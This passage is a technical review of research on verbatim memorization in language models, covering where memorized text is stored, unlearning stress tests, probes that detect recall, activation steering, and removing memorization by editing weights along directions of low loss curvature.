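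*R* was above 50% in most layers, but only about 30% in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 and in attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorized information, which agrees with the gradient results of Stoehr and colleagues for the lower layers. But they note that even in these components, the control model's weights account for a good part of the recall, so isolating the memory of even one token would be hard.

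The high *R* values elsewhere are weaker evidence against a dedicated store than they seem. The treatment model's input to layer 8 already contains whatever layers 1 to 7 have added. If the lower layers stored the passage and the upper ones only turned the result into a word, the upper layers would all have a high *R*. The experiment shows that recitation uses general machinery, but it does little to rule out storage in a few low layers.

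### Stress tests for unlearning

The paper breaks down by method the unlearning tests that Stanford AI Lab summarised, in which altered prompts drew out passages that an edit had seemed to erase. Huang and colleagues ran them on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages that the model recited for 50 tokens after a 50-token prefix. They compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the passage less probable.
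- Sparse fine-tuning is Stoehr and colleagues' method of training only the highest-gradient weights.
- Neuron pruning zeroes the 0.1% of neurons that hard concrete selects.

They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some started where the original prefix did but ran up to 20 tokens further into the passage, and some started later. Others replaced one word at a time with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the original text, counting only the best result among the altered prompts.

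| Method | Original prefix | Shifted prefixes | Reworded prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Some of the extra tokens may be lucky guesses, because taking the best of 1,000 attempts favours longer matches and the table has no comparison with a model that never saw the passages. But lucky guesses can't explain the complete recitations. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% with the original prefix to 56% with the altered ones.

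Pruning held up better, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text when given an altered prefix. Accuracy, measured by giving the model the true text up to each token, fell by 24.8 percentage points on the target passages and by 9.4 on other memorized passages. The model had recited each target perfectly before pruning, so it still predicted about 75% of the target tokens correctly afterward. Its recitations stopped after about 4 tokens because one wrong token can throw off the rest, not because the passage had been erased. A prompt that starts after the wrong token can therefore restart the recitation.

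The paper gives no figures for how much the other two methods reduce the model's general ability, and cites earlier studies for the claim that they raise perplexity on other text. Researchers have since run similar stress tests on an edit based on loss curvature.

Wei and colleagues measured side effects more carefully. They took texts that they had inserted 256 times, tried to make the 8-billion-parameter model forget half of them, and checked whether it kept the other half. They defined successful forgetting as matching the twin model that never saw the insertions. They tried three methods, different from those above, and none reached this target. All three weakened the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep and its performance on texts it had never seen.

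### Whether a passage could still have its own small store

Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that verbatim memorization is so intertwined with language modelling that it will be very difficult to remove without degrading the model. The unlearning results support this for current methods, but they don't rule out the existence of weights that would remove the memorization without that damage.

Memorized content can depend on general features and still be stored separately. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic models, memorized wrong answers built on the ordinary calculation but could be removed with little harm to it. A language model could similarly use ordinary grammar and attention to recite a paragraph while a few weights supply the words that can't be predicted from grammar.

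General knowledge of English doesn't determine the order of shuffled tokens, so when the treatment model recites a shuffled passage, the order must come from weight changes caused by the injected copies. It is still unclear whether those changes are concentrated enough to find and specific enough to remove.

Huang and colleagues partly tested this dependence by freezing a model's attention heads while it trained on data with injected passages. At one injection per 10,000 examples, the model still memorized most of what it otherwise would, so the feed-forward blocks (35% of the weights) can store the new information while relying on attention patterns learned from ordinary text. But at one injection per 50,000 examples, the model memorized nothing when only the feed-forward blocks or only the attention heads could change, so rarer passages seem to require changes to both.

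Lasy and colleagues propose a compact trigger, and Eichin and colleagues stopped recall by zeroing a few weights. Neither shows that a passage has its own store, because a small set of weights shared by many passages would give the same results.

The paired models would allow a more direct test. A researcher could inject many passages, copy small groups of weights from the control model into the treatment model, and look for a group whose replacement erases one passage under every altered prompt but leaves the others intact. Dankers and Titov ran a similar test by swapping layers, but they tracked the wrong labels as a group and replaced whole layers at a time.

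## Detecting recall from attention patterns and hidden states

Even if nobody can isolate the weights that store a passage, a developer could monitor a model's activations and intervene when it starts to recite. The developer would need a detector that can tell, from the activations alone, whether the model is recalling a training text or composing a new one. The model's confidence in its next token doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because the model can be just as confident about the next number in a list that was not in its training data. Researchers have trained detectors on attention weights and on hidden states, meaning the residual stream and the neuron activations at each token.

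### Classifying attention patterns

*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) used attention weights to test Prashanth and colleagues' division of memorized text into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. If the three rely on different mechanisms, a classifier should be able to distinguish them by the model's attention weights.

The researchers ran 64-token samples from the Pile, both 32-extractable and unmemorized, through three Pythia models. Each attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid of weights that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one. Viewed as an image, the grid has a vertical bar where many later tokens attend to a line break, and a diagonal line where a phrase repeats. The researchers therefore combined the heads in each layer into one grid and trained small convolutional networks on these grids.

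They compared 54 ways of sorting the samples into three or four classes. For each, they calculated the F1 score of every class, which combines the share of the network's assignments to that class that are right with the share of the class that it finds. They ranked each division by its worst class:

| Division of the samples | Lowest F1 score |
|---|---|
| Unmemorized, guessed, all other memorized text | 89.0% |
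| Unmemorized, reconstruction, all other memorized text | 87.7% |
| Best division into four classes | 72.8% |
| Unmemorized, recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% |

Dentan and colleagues adopted the top-scoring taxonomy and named its classes unmemorized, guessed and recalled. A guessed text is one whose suffix the model can largely infer from the prefix, because the text follows a template or because the prefix and suffix overlap heavily. Most of the improvement came from merging recitation with recollection, and the broader definition of guessing added only 1.3 points.

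Their networks had the most trouble with recollected texts, which have few duplicates. The researchers concluded that memorization from a few exposures has no attention mechanism of its own and may be an illusion, much as Huang and colleagues had argued about memorization from a single exposure. But the networks could often recognise recollected texts, given that random guessing among four classes would score about 25%. The researchers also deliberately kept training short to favour obvious patterns. Two texts could produce similar attention patterns while relying on different weights. Eichin and colleagues found that recited and recollected texts respond differently to training on other data.

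The high score for guessed texts partly results from how the researchers defined them. Their rules test for overlap between prefix and suffix, and overlapping text produces diagonal lines in the attention grid even if it was not in the model's training data.

### Why low and high layers both seemed responsible

To find the attention weights that distinguish each class, Dentan and colleagues traced the decisions of their trained networks back to the grids:

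1. For each sample and each class *t*, compute *B*<sub>t</sub>, which marks the attention weights that could push the network towards that class. They used guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every step.
2. Subtract the average over the other classes from the result for the correct class *c*: *C* = *B*<sub>c</sub> − (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ<sub>t≠c</sub> *B*<sub>t</sub>, where *N* is the number of classes. This removes features common to all classes, such as each token's attention to itself.
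3. Set negative values to zero, rescale, and multiply by the actual attention weights.
4. Keep the largest value across heads and average over all the samples in the class.

In Pythia-12B, the attention patterns of guessed texts were most distinctive at layer 6, where diagonal lines linked the suffix to the prefix. The patterns of recalled texts were most distinctive in the last layer, just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. The patterns of unmemorized texts were distinctive in the middle layers.

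Dentan and colleagues reconcile two earlier findings by distinguishing recall from guessing. Stoehr and colleagues had linked memorization to an attention head in a low layer, while Menta and colleagues had reduced it by disabling attention in the highest layers. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages Stoehr's group used were snippets of code, whose strict syntax makes much of the suffix predictable. The low-layer result could therefore reflect guessing, while the high-layer result reflects recall.

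This is probably only part of the explanation. Even in Eichin and colleagues' sample, which had no repeating sequences, nearly all recall in Pythia-1B depended on a head in the lowest layer. The marking method could miss such a head because step 2 removes whatever is common to all classes, so a layer needed for every kind of text would score low even if recall were impossible without it. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is indirect and that they did not test it by disabling attention.

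*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) gives more direct evidence that recall depends on nearby tokens. Inserting a full stop after every word of memorized speeches made Pythia-1B much worse at predicting the next word. With a full stop only after every ten words, the model predicted nearly everything correctly except the word immediately after each full stop.

### Probes on hidden states

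Slonski also trained probes to detect recall from Pythia-1B's hidden states. Slonski first collected 100 texts that the model had memorized, such as speeches, Bible passages and licences, and paired each with an unmemorized text of similar style and length. If a famous speech had been paired with a random web page, the probe might only have learned to recognise speeches.

The pairs supplied 10,000 labelled tokens. Slonski scored each activation by Cohen's *d*, the difference between its averages on memorized and unmemorized tokens, divided by the pooled standard deviation. Neurons in the feed-forward blocks separated the two groups best, and the best one in layer 10 classified 99% of the tokens correctly.

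Slonski used a second neuron in layer 10 to label about 400 million tokens of web text and books, then selected a million memorized and a million unmemorized tokens to train the probes. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out tokens, and accuracy was already very high at layer 3. Because the labels came from the neuron, the 99.9% figure mostly measures how well the probes can predict another part of the same model.

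Accuracy stayed near 100% on a smaller set of memorized and unmemorized texts of the same types. This is the more convincing result, although Slonski doesn't make clear whether these texts were separate from the ones used to choose the neuron. Slonski also doesn't report the accuracy of a simple loss threshold on the same tokens, so we can't tell how much the hidden states improve on it.

The probe's output over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech shows how early in the network it can detect recall. The output ranges from 0 (unmemorized) to 100 (memorized).

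| Text | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmemorized speech | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, introduced as a Bible passage | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| The same, after five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorized speech | 64.2 | 82.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| The same, after five exact copies of itself | 60.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

In the lowest layers, the probe responds strongly to hints that a text is famous. By layer 9 of 16, it separates memorized from unmemorized speeches almost perfectly, unless other memorized speeches come first. Those earlier speeches raise the score of an unmemorized speech but hardly change the model's predictions, so the probe can falsely detect recall. The scores usually fall to zero after the first 20 tokens, which suggests that a detector should wait before acting.

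These measurements support detecting recall partway through the network, before the model produces the token. Chen and colleagues likewise found that memorized tokens become highly predictable well before the final layer. Predicting before training which texts a model will memorize is a different task, which *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) still lists as an open problem.

### What else a probe might detect

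**Confidence.** Researchers usually select memorized texts because the model predicts them with high confidence, so a probe could learn to detect confidence instead of memorization. Slonski found one number in the residual stream that tracked confidence. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction was about −0.7. To avoid relying on such a signal, Slonski checked candidate neurons on repeated text, recalled facts and simple patterns, all labelled as unmemorized. The last row of the table suggests that this worked to some extent, since the score fell for a speech that had just appeared five times, even though such text is very easy to predict.

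A later version of the probe weakened this separation. To reduce false alarms, Slonski trained it to predict (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)² for memorized tokens, which is 1 at zero loss and 0 at a loss of 2 or more. The new probe gave lower scores to texts that the model predicted badly, but it did this by learning to estimate loss. Results can also depend on how researchers measure the output. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with planted secrets, the average loss over the first 20 tokens could stay flat while other measures showed damage to the model's recall.

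**Templates.** Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the first probe classified as memorized even though their average loss was above 2. In 79.2%, only a few tokens had high loss, often because a website had reused a template with different names. Another 18% were calls to action, such as "Click here to...", or short disclaimers. Slonski counts the first group as memorized but not the second.

Many probes try to detect training-set membership, meaning whether the model saw a text during training, even if it can't recite it. *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) averaged each layer's activations over a text and trained a small classifier on the averages, typically using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The classifier's AUC was 0.98 on books and 0.99 on Wikipedia articles. But in both datasets the members were older than the non-members, and heuristics that used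 only the texts, not the model, reached 0.964 and 0.987.

Across all the text experiments, including a benchmark without this date gap, LUMIA exceeded an AUC of 0.6 in about 65% of cases, compared with 44.5% for earlier methods. Some of that advantage may come from reporting the result from the best of up to 36 layers for each model.

**Wording.** Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran the strictest controls. A probe can always separate one memorized licence from one control by recognising the words, so they trained on several memorized texts and their controls and tested on a text it had not seen. The controls were close paraphrases. "Permission is hereby granted", for example, became "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They then measured

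gap = (accuracy on memorized text against paraphrase) − (accuracy on paraphrase against second paraphrase)

The second term estimates how well a probe can separate two similar texts when neither is memorized. It reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B (chance is 0.5). Without this control, researchers would have mistaken much of the separability for memorization. The gap averaged 0.347 over the layers of Pythia-70M, 0.191 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 in Mistral-7B.

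Rupa and Andy also tested an untrained Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything. Its average gap was 0.188, against 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts. More than half of the gap therefore appeared without memorization, perhaps because an original licence differs from its paraphrases in ways that the second term misses. The rest is better evidence of memorization, especially since the trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 in layer 4, while the untrained model's was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last.

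### Whether detectors transfer

Rupa and Andy showed that a probe can transfer to new texts within a model, including a different type of text, but they trained new probes for each model. Slonski tested one model and expects the probes to need adjustment for others. Dentan and colleagues found that the same three-way division worked best in all three Pythia sizes, but this does not show that a network trained on one model would work on another. They did not test other model families.

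*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on fine-tuned transformers to tell whether a text was in a model's training data also worked, without retraining, on three other kinds of language model, including ones without attention. The standard methods based on the model's output probabilities also transferred, so this result doesn't require an internal mechanism that all these models share. *AttenMIA* (2026) found that models attended more sharply to texts from their training data than to other texts, and that removing tokens from the training texts changed the attention pattern more.

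### Steering the model away from recall

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights alone. Slonski used the direction *w* that the probe had learned, scaled to length 1, to change the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − α (*h* · *w*)² *w*

A search algorithm set the strength α for each layer, aiming to raise the loss on memorized texts to the level of unmemorized ones without changing the loss on unmemorized texts. Given Martin Luther King's line about children who will one day live in a "nation", the steered model predicted "house" (22%), "place" (11%) or "world" (6%) instead. Slonski reports almost no change on unmemorized texts, but the search had optimised for this, and the paper doesn't measure the effect on other tasks.

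Slonski concluded that the probe had found features that cause recall, but Rupa and Andy's results suggest that their own probe did not. They removed its direction completely from layer 4 of Pythia-70M, which cut the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting. The average log-probability of the recited tokens fell by at most 0.116, so on average each token kept at least about 89% of its probability. A direction can therefore indicate that a text is memorized even if the model doesn't need that direction to recite it.

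Strong steering may also stop recitation regardless of its direction. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while pushing its activations along randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions, most of them inactive. Strong pushes reduced recitation in all three layers they tested, whichever feature they used.

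Steering raised the perplexity of the model's paraphrases to 1.9 times its unsteered level on average, and to 2.17 times in the worst case, which came from steering the earliest layer. Some outputs became incoherent. Suri and colleagues nevertheless call the damage minimal. Slonski did not compare steering along the probe's direction with steering along random directions at the same strength, so its success is weak evidence that the probe had found a cause.

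Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried to limit the damage by steering only at selected tokens. They first compared the model with a reference model that had seen the texts less often:

ω<sub>t</sub> = log *p*(token *t*) − log *p*<sub>ref</sub>(token *t*)

Suppose the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models assign high probability to "is" after "phone number", so ω is near zero there. Only the model that memorized the number assigns high probability to its digits, so ω is high for those. This separates memorized tokens from predictable ones better than checking for high probabilities. Scores from Pythia-2.8B and its reference predicted which tokens Pythia-6.9B had learned from seeing a text, with an AUC of 0.95. Pythia-6.9B's own confidence reached only 0.48, no better than chance.

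The researchers used these scores to find a probe direction *u*, which responds to tokens with high ω, and a separate steering direction *v*, which makes those tokens less likely. After that, the reference model isn't needed. As the model runs, the method subtracts β(*u* · *h*)*v* from the activation *h*, where β sets the strength, but only if |*u* · *h*| exceeds a threshold. In small test models, steering at every token stopped recitation equally well but raised perplexity by 2.4 to 4.1 points more than steering only above the threshold.

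On Pythia, the cost was still substantial:

| | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Selective steering | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |
| Slimming | 14.5% | 23.4 | 33.5% | 18.9 |

Slimming, one of the neuron-search methods that Chang and colleagues tested, left more memorized text but did much less damage. The better choice depends on how much recitation a developer can accept.

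The probe is also a loose detector of recall. In later comparisons, Zhang and colleagues set its threshold so that it fired at about 10% of tokens in text. Steering only when it fired at two tokens in a row reduced the side effects, but often the benefits as well. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on healthcare texts, the model reproduced 91% of the continuations they tested. Steering under the looser rule cut this to 3% but raised perplexity from 1.1 to 20.9. Under the stricter rule, perplexity rose only to 1.8, but the model reproduced 60%. When they fine-tuned the model on eight copies of each personal record, it still recited 84% of the records in full under the looser rule and all under the stricter one.

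## Separating memorization from generalization by loss curvature

Activation steering leaves memorized text in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it without first locating the neurons that hold each passage. They sorted directions in weight space by loss curvature and deleted the flattest ones, which stopped most verbatim recall in a language model with 7 billion weights. This also damaged arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, so the flat directions support more than memorized text.

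A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. Its curvature measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move along it. Near a low point of the loss, moving a distance δ along a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about ½*c*δ². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by about 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

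### Sharp curvature around single examples

Earlier research linked memorization to high curvature. If a network has memorized an example, a small disturbance can make its answer wrong, so the loss on that example rises steeply.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured a related quantity by disturbing the pixels of a training image instead of the network's weights. They nudged every pixel up or down at random by a small step *h* and recorded how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changed. An image's score is the squared change, averaged over *n* random nudges *v*<sub>i</sub> and all *T* epochs of training:

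Curv(*x*) = (1/*nT*) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖∇<sub>x</sub>*L*<sub>t</sub>(*x* + *hv*<sub>i</sub>) − ∇<sub>x</sub>*L*<sub>t</sub>(*x*)‖²

Averaging over epochs matters because curvature around the training images rises until the network starts to overfit, then falls. Once the network classifies every image correctly, further training mostly raises its confidence, and a small change to an image barely affects a confident answer.

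Garg and colleagues compared their curvature scores with published memorization scores, which estimate how much a network's answer for an image depends on having trained on it. Computing the published scores required training thousands of networks, while computing curvature requires only one. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These similarities are limited evidence of agreement, because two lists of mostly positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if the scores for many individual images differ substantially.

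The test on wrong labels is more convincing. With 10% of the labels changed, curvature separated mislabelled images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.999 on MNIST, 0.929 on CIFAR-10 and 0.843 on CIFAR-100. Curvature also revealed a flaw in ImageNet, where 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of identical pictures with different labels. A network can fit such pairs only by memorizing them.

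Curvature is less informative about individual images in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the average curvature around the training images rose as the models began to reproduce them, but the curvature around a single image did not predict how often the model copied it.

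For text, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that the loss is similarly sharp with respect to the weights. After narrow fine-tuning of Pythia-70M, the loss on the fine-tuning data curved sharply along the direction of later updates. Further training on ordinary text could therefore erase what the model had learned, even when the gradients on the two datasets did not conflict.

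### Averaging reverses the order

Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, which turns this relationship around. Suppose that one direction in weight space helps to reproduce a single memorized example out of 1,000, and that another serves a general skill that every example uses:

| Direction | Curvature for each example that uses it | Examples that use it | Average curvature |
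|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Shared | 1 | All | 1 |

The memorizing direction is 100 times sharper than the shared one for the memorized example, but ten times flatter when averaged over the whole sample.

Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of different examples largely cancel in the average. The form of curvature they measure is never negative, so averaging dilutes these directions rather than cancelling them.

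If the argument is right, a researcher can sort directions from sharp to flat without knowing which examples the network has memorized, and expect to find the memorized content at the flat end. This is a different kind of location from a layer or a group of neurons. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the researchers' company, Goodfire, says that memorization may or may not occupy a particular layer or attention head, but that many memorized examples share a region of the curvature spectrum.

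### Deleting the flat directions

Computing the full curvature is impractical. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, and its curvature matrix would have an entry for every pair of them, or 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices with 116 million entries in total.

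K-FAC approximates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities react to small changes in the weights. For the loss that language models use, this matches the average curvature when the "correct" answers come from the model's own predictions. The edit changes one feed-forward weight matrix *W* at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. At each position, record the vector *a* that enters *W* and the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. To compute the loss, draw the next token from the model's own predictions, so that the method needs no labels.
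2. Average over all positions to get *A* = E[*aa*<sup>T</sup>] and *G* = E[*gg*<sup>T</sup>]. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information of *W* by multiplying every entry of *G* by every entry of *A*, written *G* ⊗ *A*.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. The eigenvectors *v*<sub>j</sub> of *A* are perpendicular directions in the input, and the eigenvalue μ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the activations usually point along *v*<sub>j</sub>. The eigenvectors *u*<sub>i</sub> of *G* are directions in the output, and λ<sub>i</sub> measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along *u*<sub>i</sub>.
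4. Rewrite the weights in terms of these directions: *C*<sub>ij</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*Wv*<sub>j</sub>. Each coefficient measures how strongly *W* turns input along *v*<sub>j</sub> into output along *u*<sub>i</sub>.
5. Give each pair a curvature mass, Π<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>.
6. Keep the pairs with the largest mass until they make up a chosen share ρ of the total, and set all other coefficients to zero.
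7. Rebuild the matrix from the pairs that remain: *W*′ = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>.

For example, suppose *G* has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and *A* has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The four pairs have masses of 72, 18, 8 and 2, which add up to 100. With ρ = 0.6, only the first pair is kept, and with ρ = 0.9, the first two are. If a few pairs also hold most of the mass in a real matrix, keeping 60% of the mass can mean deleting far more than 40% of the coefficients.

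Before editing anything, the researchers checked whether memorized text relies more on the flat directions. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, activations along the flattest half of the input directions were 23.1% stronger on memorized text than on other text. Along the sharpest tenth, they were 26% stronger on the other text. Both kinds of text use both ends of the spectrum, but to different degrees.

### Recall after the edit

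To test the edit, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training corpus that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prefix. They chose the settings on half of the passages and tested on the other half. A second test used 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The best settings kept 60% of the curvature mass in two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32.

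They compared the result with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to forget, here the first half of the training passages, to learn which weights to switch off. Singular-value truncation, which uses no data, splits a weight matrix into components ordered by strength and deletes the weakest. The table gives exact recall and perplexity on ordinary text.

| Method | Test passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
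|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The methods differed most on the quotations. BalancedSubnet, which had been trained on web passages, left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit suppressed recall of both kinds of text without a list of targets. The edited model recited only 8.8% of the test passages even when up to a quarter of the tokens could differ, so the edit did more than change one token in each passage.

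The edited model usually wrote something fluent in place of the memorized text, while the BalancedSubnet model often repeated the word "measure". But on ordinary text, BalancedSubnet better preserved the original model's ranking of likely next tokens (0.97 versus 0.91 for the edited model, where 1 is identical).

Some famous text survived the K-FAC edit. For example, the model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. This might be because a text that recurs often enough in the sample raises the average curvature of the directions it uses. A few examples can't establish this explanation, and some famous lines did not survive.

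The edit worked less well in the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. It reduced recall of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 57.0% for BalancedSubnet, but it raised perplexity from 23.2 to 26.5, compared with 25.4 for BalancedSubnet.

Merullo and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' stress test, which shifts the starting point of the prompt. The shift increased the average match with the original text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in the model edited with K-FAC, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the model edited with BalancedSubnet. Merullo and colleagues describe both methods as far less sensitive to this test than the ones Huang and colleagues tried. The absolute increases are smaller, but the match still roughly doubled, a slightly larger proportional increase than for gradient ascent. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training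 could bring some back.

### Wrong labels in a vision transformer

The results for images are stronger. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. They then edited the feed-forward blocks in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

| | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to mislabelled images | Accuracy on new images |
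|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the K-FAC edit, the network classified mislabelled training images almost as accurately as images it had never seen, as we would expect if the edit had removed the memorized labels and kept the general ability to recognise objects. Random damage that flipped the weakest predictions doesn't explain this well, because the edit also improved accuracy on new images, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Accuracy on new images was still below the 77.2% that the same kind of network reached when trained without wrong labels.

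Editing two layers was enough here, although Maini and colleagues had found that most single layers of an image classifier were redundant for memorization. The results are compatible because deleting directions in the first and last layers may interrupt recall even if other layers hold part of the information. The two studies also used different networks.

In copies trained with more weight decay, memorized and clean images generally differed more in how strongly they activated the sharp and flat directions. Weight decay also helps the general solution displace the memorized one in networks trained on modular addition.

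### From logic to arithmetic

Language models have many abilities that fall between recitation and reasoning. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of tasks and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept.

| Type of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
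| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recall | 3–16% |

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the edited model's accuracy dropped from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep in three cities, it worked out the right number for each city (20, 80 and 160) in the same words as the original model, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same test hardly changed.

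The boundaries between these groups are less clear than they appear in the table. On a benchmark of 27 difficult tasks, accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The model kept 40% of its original accuracy on the arithmetic task and 88% of its original accuracy on a task about following directions.

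The edit barely affected accuracy on common types of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%. The researchers ordered the types of fact by a rough measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Activations on simple sums were spread across the curvature spectrum similarly to activations on memorized text, but both explanations predict this, so the result can't be used to choose between them.

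The method would struggle to distinguish rare general skills from memorized examples because average curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction. If only one example in 1,000 involves a sum, a direction that helps with every sum and has curvature 100 on each has an average curvature of 0.1, the same as the memorizing direction in the earlier table. The method therefore doesn't justify calling the flat end of the spectrum "memorization."

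A developer who mainly wants to stop a model from reciting text may also prefer the side effects of BalancedSubnet, which left GSM8K accuracy at 61.0% but damaged some other tasks more, including word sorting.

### Choosing where to cut

The K-FAC edit needs some known memorized text for tuning, but not a list of the passages to forget. Merullo and colleagues used labelled memorized passages to test cut-offs from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three layers. They hope researchers will eventually be able to choose the layers without labels. Because they picked the layers by trial, the edit's success at layers 23 to 25 is poor evidence that those layers store the text. Other experiments on recall in transformers had mostly pointed to lower layers.

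The second difficulty for the curvature account is that a simpler method, singular-value truncation, matched the K-FAC edit on the 7-billion-weight model at slightly lower perplexity, using only the weight matrices in layer 21. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may delete similar things because a matrix's strongest components may happen to line up with the directions its inputs use most, but they didn't test this directly.

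K-FAC did have advantages elsewhere. In the smaller language model, truncation left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7%, and in the vision transformer it recovered fewer true labels. It can also produce odd text, such as sentences without function words, though the researchers saw only two cases in their samples. They didn't report a control that deletes random directions until perplexity rises by the same amount, which would show how much of the lost recall comes from general damage.

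Another weakness is that curvature describes the effect of small steps, while deleting a direction can be a large step. Suppose a direction has curvature 0.1 and a coefficient of 2. By the formula ½*c*δ², setting the coefficient to zero raises the loss by 0.2. Deleting a direction with curvature 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 raises it by only 0.125. The K-FAC edit ranks directions by curvature alone, so it would delete the first and keep the second.

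Researchers have also used flat directions to write new information into a model. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) computed the K-FAC curvature on text representing the abilities they wanted to preserve. They then trained the model on new facts, removing the sharp components from every update. The model's general abilities, measured on tests including GSM8K, fell by less than 1% on average. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies the same constraint to both learning and unlearning.

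These results suggest that small weight changes along flat directions have little effect on a model's general abilities. But the benchmarks would not reveal whether an edit had overwritten memorized passages, so these directions could still store memorized content.

### Exact curvature in small networks

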